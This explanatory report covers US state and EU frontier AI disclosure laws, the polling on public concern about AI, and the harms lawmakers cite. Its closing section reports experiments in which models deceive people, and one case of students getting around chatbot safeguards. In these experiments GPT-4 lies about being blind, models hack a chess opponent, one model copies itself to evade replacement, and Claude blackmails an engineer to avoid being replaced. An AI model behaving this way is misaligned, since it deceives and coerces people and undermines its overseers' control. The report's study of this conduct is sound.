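# Public concern about AI harms and the disclosure rules for AI developers

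## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Related European Union rules have been in force since August 2025. The three state laws require developers to disclose information but not to reach a set level of safety.

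The state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so an older model can become a frontier model if a developer retrains it heavily. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Leading developers were publishing safety documents before any law required them to. Anthropic and OpenAI each issued one in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies jointly made a set of voluntary promises, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record, and more companies had signed by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety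 framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not bring below its own limits. No government could enforce these promises. Four major developers had made an earlier promise, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly cited a Politico report of April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British testers that access.

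In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already treated publishing a framework as good practice, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The bill therefore made this voluntary reporting compulsory and standardized.

### Whom California's law covers, and for which risks

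California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

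SB 53 has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group belongs to the upper tier. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. Companies that only use, host or build applications on somebody else's model are outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York's matching definition.

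Nearly all the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and loss exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

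- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than in a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a frontier model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage under the Act.

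This narrow definition excludes harms that build up over many separate events, such as injuries to individual chatbot users, because lawmakers applied the threshold to one incident at a time. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon fits the first item on the list, but one that coaches someone through a cyberattack does not fit the second, which covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight.

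### What developers must publish

The main public document is the safety framework, which a large frontier developer must write, post prominently on its website, put into practice and comply with. The California Legislature listed ten topics that the framework must cover. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must explain how it uses outside parties to assess risks and mitigations, and how it draws on national standards, international standards and industry practice. It must also describe how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy the model), how it handles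 critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows its own procedures. The framework must address the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight of it. Finally, the developer must say when it will revise the framework and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

The law leaves the content under each heading to the developer. A developer has to describe its thresholds, but no official tells it where to set them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analyzing an earlier draft, observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The enacted text works the same way, but it also requires a large frontier developer to comply with its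 own framework, so a promise made there becomes a legal obligation. This gives the law more force than a pure publication rule, although a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

A developer may also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The statute does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, and no agency has to approve them.

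The second public document is the transparency report, due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must provide its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. Developers can satisfy the law by including the required information in "system cards" or "model cards", the technical documents they were already publishing with their releases.

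The law requires only summaries of the assessments, so a company need not release the underlying tests. A developer may also redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

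### What only the state sees

The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally, for instance to write software or help with research, without publishing anything about it.

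California requires large frontier developers to send confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Developers must send these every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens request state documents.

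Incident reports go to the same office. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a critical safety incident, which is any of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
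- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it does not count.

The first three items all require that harm has already happened. Theft of a model's weights is not reportable under the first item if nobody is hurt, however dangerous the model. Only the last item can provide early warning, and it leaves the developer to judge whether the model was deceptive and whether the episode materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

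A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, if it first designates that rule by regulation.

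Incident reports are exempt from public records requests too. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will see at most an annual summary. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Lawmakers justified the secrecy by saying the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

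Employees are the remaining source of information. A frontier developer may not stop or punish a "covered employee" for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The whistleblower provisions use broader definitions than the rest of the Act. They apply to all foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold, and unauthorized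 access to weights counts as a critical safety incident even when it damages only property.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. The wording could cover a claim in an interview or a blog post, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. A statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

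A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

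### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have largely copied California. New York and Illinois adopted its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a single regulatory template that all three states share. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

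New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to SB 53. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The European Union's binding law is the AI Act of 2024. Developers can voluntarily sign and follow the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act.

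| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
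| What is public | Safety framework; transparency reports | The same, plus a list of registered large developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of its findings | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or limit systemic risk |
| What only an authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk (Office of Emergency Services) | The same (an office in the Department of Financial Services) | The same (state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General) | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports (the Commission's AI Office) |
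| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
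| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The most visible difference between New York and California is New York's shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* starts the 72 hours when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the report by prolonging its inquiry. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while in California it need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact persons, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's operating costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate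 a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

New York's office may write rules, a power its counterparts in California and Illinois lack. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what followed an incident, if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the Legislature would then have to enact. Unlike the other two states' laws, New York's amended act contains no whistleblower protections.

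Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with the law's framework and transparency provisions, and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily.

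The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, the starting date that summaries usually give, but some of its duties begin later. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from that day. Transparency reports and incident reports have no separate date, so they also start then. The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, as does the audit duty (or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later). During 2027, large developers must therefore summarize risk assessments that they conducted under a framework Illinois does not yet require them to have. This will make little difference to companies that already publish a framework for California.

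The European rules differ from the American ones because they require more than disclosure. The AI Act obliges a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to keep the model adequately secure. The Code of Practice explains how. Signatories identify systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and do not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The developer still chooses the level, much as in California, but the AI Office receives the full framework and a full report on each model and can question both. The public may see less than it does in California, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or limit systemic risk.

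Maximum fines are also much higher in Europe. The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, while California can fine it up to $1 million for a single violation. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

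## What surveys show about public concern and support for disclosure rules

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want more regulation of it. When a pollster asked in June 2026 about requiring companies to publish safety tests, nearly nine in ten supported the idea. These findings are separate, because someone can be uneasy about AI without worrying about any harm that California's law covers, or worry about those harms without having a view on what companies should publish.

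The most reliable figures come from probability samples, for which pollsters select people at random instead of relying on volunteers. Pew Research Center, the AP-NORC Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center all use panels recruited this way. Many other AI polls use people who signed up to take surveys online, and pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population.

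### General unease

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally.

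The share of Americans concerned about AI was 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But Gallup (2026), which uses different questions in its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults.

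Three national polls followed the incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents undergoing tests broke into a real company's systems. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC Center's survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, which has a margin of error of 2.9 points. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans. CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and that their views did not closely follow party or age.

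In the third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac had asked the same question in March, before the incidents, and the results differed little. The incidents may have changed what people fear about AI, but they did not make the public more pessimistic overall on this measure.

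Evidence from other countries is thinner. Pew researchers Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary, and a separate survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI. Confidence that governments could regulate AI varied far more in the KPMG study, from 45% in the United Kingdom and 49% in the United States to 86% in China. These figures are more than three years old and concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence of whether Europeans wanted the disclosure duties that the EU adopted.

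### Which harms worry people

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the most detailed recent figures on particular harms. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults what type of impact they thought AI would have on several areas over the next 10 years. The table gives the share who expected a somewhat or very negative impact.

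| Area | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 74% | 65% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 57% | 45% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 58% | 37% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 46% | 33% |

Democrats were more pessimistic in every area, but the two parties ranked the areas in nearly the same order. The widest gap, 21 points, was on the environment. An earlier round of the survey, in February and March, covered other subjects. In that round, 48% expected AI to harm mental health and 57% expected it to help medical research. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in the two rounds where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Privacy also ranked ahead of jobs as a concern in a spring 2026 Fox News poll of registered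 voters, where 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

Many more Americans expect AI to cut jobs in general than fear for their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Among employed Americans, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025, according to the poll's trend figures (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

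Annenberg's 13 areas did not include weapons or loss of control, so its figures cannot show how people rank those dangers against privacy or jobs. The September polls come closer to allowing that comparison. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities of both parties agreed on both goals. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

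When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, however, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News also found more concern about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. California's law only partly reflects these concerns, since it leaves out cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help.

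The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, and the American state laws both concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither lists privacy, online child safety or employment, where the public expects the most damage. This difference is partly due to the survey questions. Annenberg asked whether AI's effect would be good or bad, not how severe it could be, and a person may reasonably expect a loss of privacy while considering an engineered epidemic much worse. Experts who work on AI rules were choosing risks by how much harm a single model could do.

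### Support for regulation, and for publishing safety tests

Support for more regulation is high in every recent poll, but the level depends on what pollsters ask. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68% said "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a scale of answers in March and April, and 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more". *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a lower figure because its question set the risks of AI against promoting innovation.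 The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup study in which 80% supported rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

| Pollster and date | What respondents considered | Support for more or stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% |
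| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation or less | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | A scale that included "much more" and "somewhat more" regulated | 75% |
| Gallup, 2025, cited by Public Citizen | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
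| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |

Support ranged from 59% to 86% because the surveys asked different questions. The gap is too wide to come from people changing their minds within about a year. Support was highest when pollsters said a rule was meant to improve safety and mentioned no competing goal except speed.

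These questions concern regulation or standards, whereas the state laws are mainly about disclosure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has the question closest to those laws. On 18 and 19 June 2026, the survey company asked 1,690 adults whether they supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Of these, 55% strongly supported the rule, 34% supported it and 11% were opposed. Strong support was highest among people aged 65 and over, at 63%, compared with 47% among those under 30.

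This result needs some caution because Verasight recruits only part of its panel at random, by post and text message. It recruits the rest through targeted online advertising, so the stated margin of error of 2.8 points is less reliable than it would be for a fully random sample. The published answers to this question also don't include "not sure", which many of the same people chose where it was available. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and AI companies, 35% were not sure. When it asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular Anthropic model, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Some of the 89% probably had no settled view on publishing safety tests but thought it sounded sensible.

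The rule in the survey question is also stronger than California's law, which requires only summaries. The law might disappoint respondents who wanted to see test results.

People also did not prefer disclosure to stricter rules. In the same Verasight poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, the same share as supported disclosure, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. California requires neither. The surveys are therefore a reason for lawmakers to act, but not a reason to stop at disclosure.

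Some polls cover a different kind of disclosure. About three-quarters of respondents in a Rutgers University poll wanted employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI was evaluating them or making decisions about them. Such a right for the people affected has little to do with whether a developer publishes its plans for catastrophic risks.

### What the surveys cannot show

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they support AI regulation. David Byler, head of research at Noble Predictive Insights, made this point about the firm's April 2025 survey of 2,527 registered voters. He said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* that for a person with an ordinary job, "you don't lose anything by regulating AI". Gallup and Quinnipiac tried to allow for this by mentioning slower development, and support remained at 80% or more.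 But 64% of AP-NORC's respondents already thought AI was developing too fast, so many people would have seen a slowdown as a benefit. A better test would mention a downside that might affect respondents themselves, such as more expensive services or a medical treatment that arrives later.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems can depend on the alternative offered, so an advocate could use the same survey to claim that support is low or high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June in which respondents had to pick one of two policies. When the choice was between required safety standards and a ban, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

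The two September polls differ in a similar way. Very few people in the CBS News poll thought AI should stop completely, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". The halt in Quinnipiac's poll was temporary and had a stated reason, which makes it easier to accept than a permanent one.

Sponsors influence these choices because they decide which questions to ask. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, an article about a 2024 poll, that he saw a public desire for a middle way between stopping AI and leaving the industry alone. When his institute offered development "with guardrails" as the middle way, people overwhelmingly chose it. This may well be what they think, but a moderate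 option between two extremes usually does well whatever the subject. The institute's findings are more credible where they agree with those of pollsters who have no position on AI, as they do on the public's basic wish for more regulation.

Answers about who should regulate are less stable. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, the tech industry itself came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26% and Congress with 24% (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Yet nine months later, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Probably few people have thought about which body should regulate, and they choose the most plausible name on the list. A complete change of opinion seems less likely.

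Concern may also be widespread without deciding votes. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Pollsters tend to get such answers when they ask about one subject at a time, because few people will call a serious matter unimportant. Navigator Research compared AI with other issues and found that inflation and the economy still came first, though more people than before wanted the president and Congress to give AI priority. Neither party has much to gain from the issue so far. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

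Finally, small changes between polls may be due to chance. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people this year and another 1,000 next year, and about half support a rule each time. The standard error of each result, which measures how far random selection typically moves it from the true figure, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two results is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 4.4 points, so a rise in support from 50% to 53% could occur even if opinion had not changed.

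Weighting makes survey results less precise, so a change has to be somewhat larger to rule out chance than it would in a simple random sample. Annenberg interviewed more than 1,300 people in each round, but after weighting, its sample was only about as informative as a simple random sample of 800. The share who thought that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between the spring and summer of 2026, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so this is not evidence of a shift. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in Pew's measure of concern from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could also be due to chance, but the jump between 2022 and 2023 is too large for that.

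### Whether public opinion produced the laws

Public opinion plausibly helped bring about disclosure rules. Concern had reached its present level two years before California acted, and majorities in both parties wanted more regulation. Advocates made politicians aware of this. Public Citizen collected favorable polls into a memo, and the AI Policy Institute lists informing policymakers among its purposes. When a survey of political battlegrounds found strong support for a federal AI agency and a government safety test, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted that lawmakers would face growing pressure to back such bills. In a statement carried by the Miami Herald (2026), Matt Levendusky of the University of Pennsylvania said that either party could benefit if it persuaded the public that it had the right approach.

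The fact that a bill's supporters cite polls is weak evidence that public opinion led to the bill. Sponsors and lobbying groups cite polls to win over other legislators after they have decided what they want. Showing that public opinion caused a law would require evidence that lawmakers changed their position or the bill's text in response to it.

The timing of California's law suggests that something other than public concern made the difference. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, when 51% of Americans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited about AI, and signed SB 53 in 2025, when 50% were. These are national figures, and opinion in California may have moved differently. But such a small change in concern cannot by itself explain why one bill failed and the next succeeded, and the contents of the bills differed much more.

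Most of the polls that seem to show a public mandate for disclosure rules came too late to influence the original laws. In June 2026, when Verasight asked about publishing safety tests, California and New York had already enacted their laws. All three governors had signed before the July incidents became public, so neither those incidents nor the September polls could have influenced their decisions, though both could affect amendments and new bills.

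The subject matter of the laws also counts against the view that lawmakers were following the public. The harms people most expect involve privacy, children and jobs, but the laws focus on weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, which AI researchers worried about and companies covered in their own safety documents. The California Legislature's stated reason was that voluntary reporting was too uneven, which is based on industry practice rather than demands from voters.

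Public opinion most likely allowed lawmakers to pass disclosure laws. A legislator who voted for one ran little risk of offending voters of either party, and AI companies had less hope of turning the public against it. However, the same voters would have accepted mandatory standards, independent testing or a power to block dangerous models, so their views cannot explain why lawmakers settled for disclosure. Experts, advocates and the companies had much more influence over that choice because, unlike most voters, they had detailed preferences about the laws' wording.

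## The harms lawmakers cite

The sponsors of the frontier AI laws justified them mainly by the danger that a powerful model could attack computer systems, escape human control or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. In the same period, lawmakers wrote separate bills about their many other worries about AI, including teenagers' suicides, faked recordings, biased decisions and lost jobs. *The RAISE Act* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 781 AI bills in 47 states early in the 2025 session.

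*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, gives the fullest list of harms. The committee took its three categories from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Malicious use includes biological attacks, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams and deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people). Malfunctions include false answers, bias and loss of human control. Systemic risks come from society's wide reliance on a few models and include unemployment, privacy violations and copyright infringement.

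The committee also separated these harms by how well established they were. It said deepfakes, bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and the displacement of workers already had "real-world impacts". SB 53 is about loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors, which the committee called "less-established" and described as subjects of continuing scientific debate.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

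AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the findings at the start of SB 53, which name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". For evidence, the Legislature pointed to a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts and to testimony at legislative hearings, but cited no experiments. It also made the wording more cautious, changing "growing evidence" of catastrophic risks in the July draft to "there is concern" about them in the enacted text.

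On biological weapons, the committee's analysis described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students tried to find out whether chatbots could help people without special training to cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards, obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and received advice on producing them. The exercise did not test whether a beginner could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. The committee also mentioned no comparison group that used only a search engine, which is a serious gap because SB 53 excludes risks from information already available elsewhere.

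The developers' own test results were better evidence. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), a press release from the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest model "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. The California committee also quoted OpenAI's warning, as well as Google's finding that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was close enough to giving significant help with major cyberattacks to trigger an internal alert. A company has little to gain from exaggerating the danger of its product, although such a warning also advertises how capable the product is. Both companies had published these results voluntarily, and legislators used them to argue for making disclosure compulsory.

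The committee's evidence on chemical weapons fits the law less well. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates for chemical warfare agents, some predicted to be more toxic than known agents. But the system was a specialized program, not a frontier model, so a developer could build the same one today without any duty under SB 53.

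The committee relied on the International AI Safety Report for its claims about cyberattacks. The committee wrote that some frontier models could find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves, which reduces the skill an attacker needs. It named power grids as a possible target but did not describe an actual attack. Gounardes's release cited real cases of misuse, such as surveillance of citizens in China and scams run from Cambodia with American models. Scams of this kind usually take modest sums from many victims, but the frontier laws count only large losses from a single incident.

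The evidence on loss of control came from experiments in which AI models deceived people or worked around their instructions:

- GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and claimed to be visually impaired when the person asked whether it was a bot.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program to make it forfeit.
- A model that was due to be replaced copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor.
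- Researchers let Anthropic's Claude learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and Claude blackmailed the engineer.

The committee acknowledged that all of this happened in research settings and that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Such tests show that a model can behave this way when researchers set up the right conditions, but they give little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use or whether the consequences would be catastrophic. The committee also cited a statement by several hundred AI experts that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the signatories knew the technology well, but their statement records their fears and adds no new data.

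### Harms that have already happened

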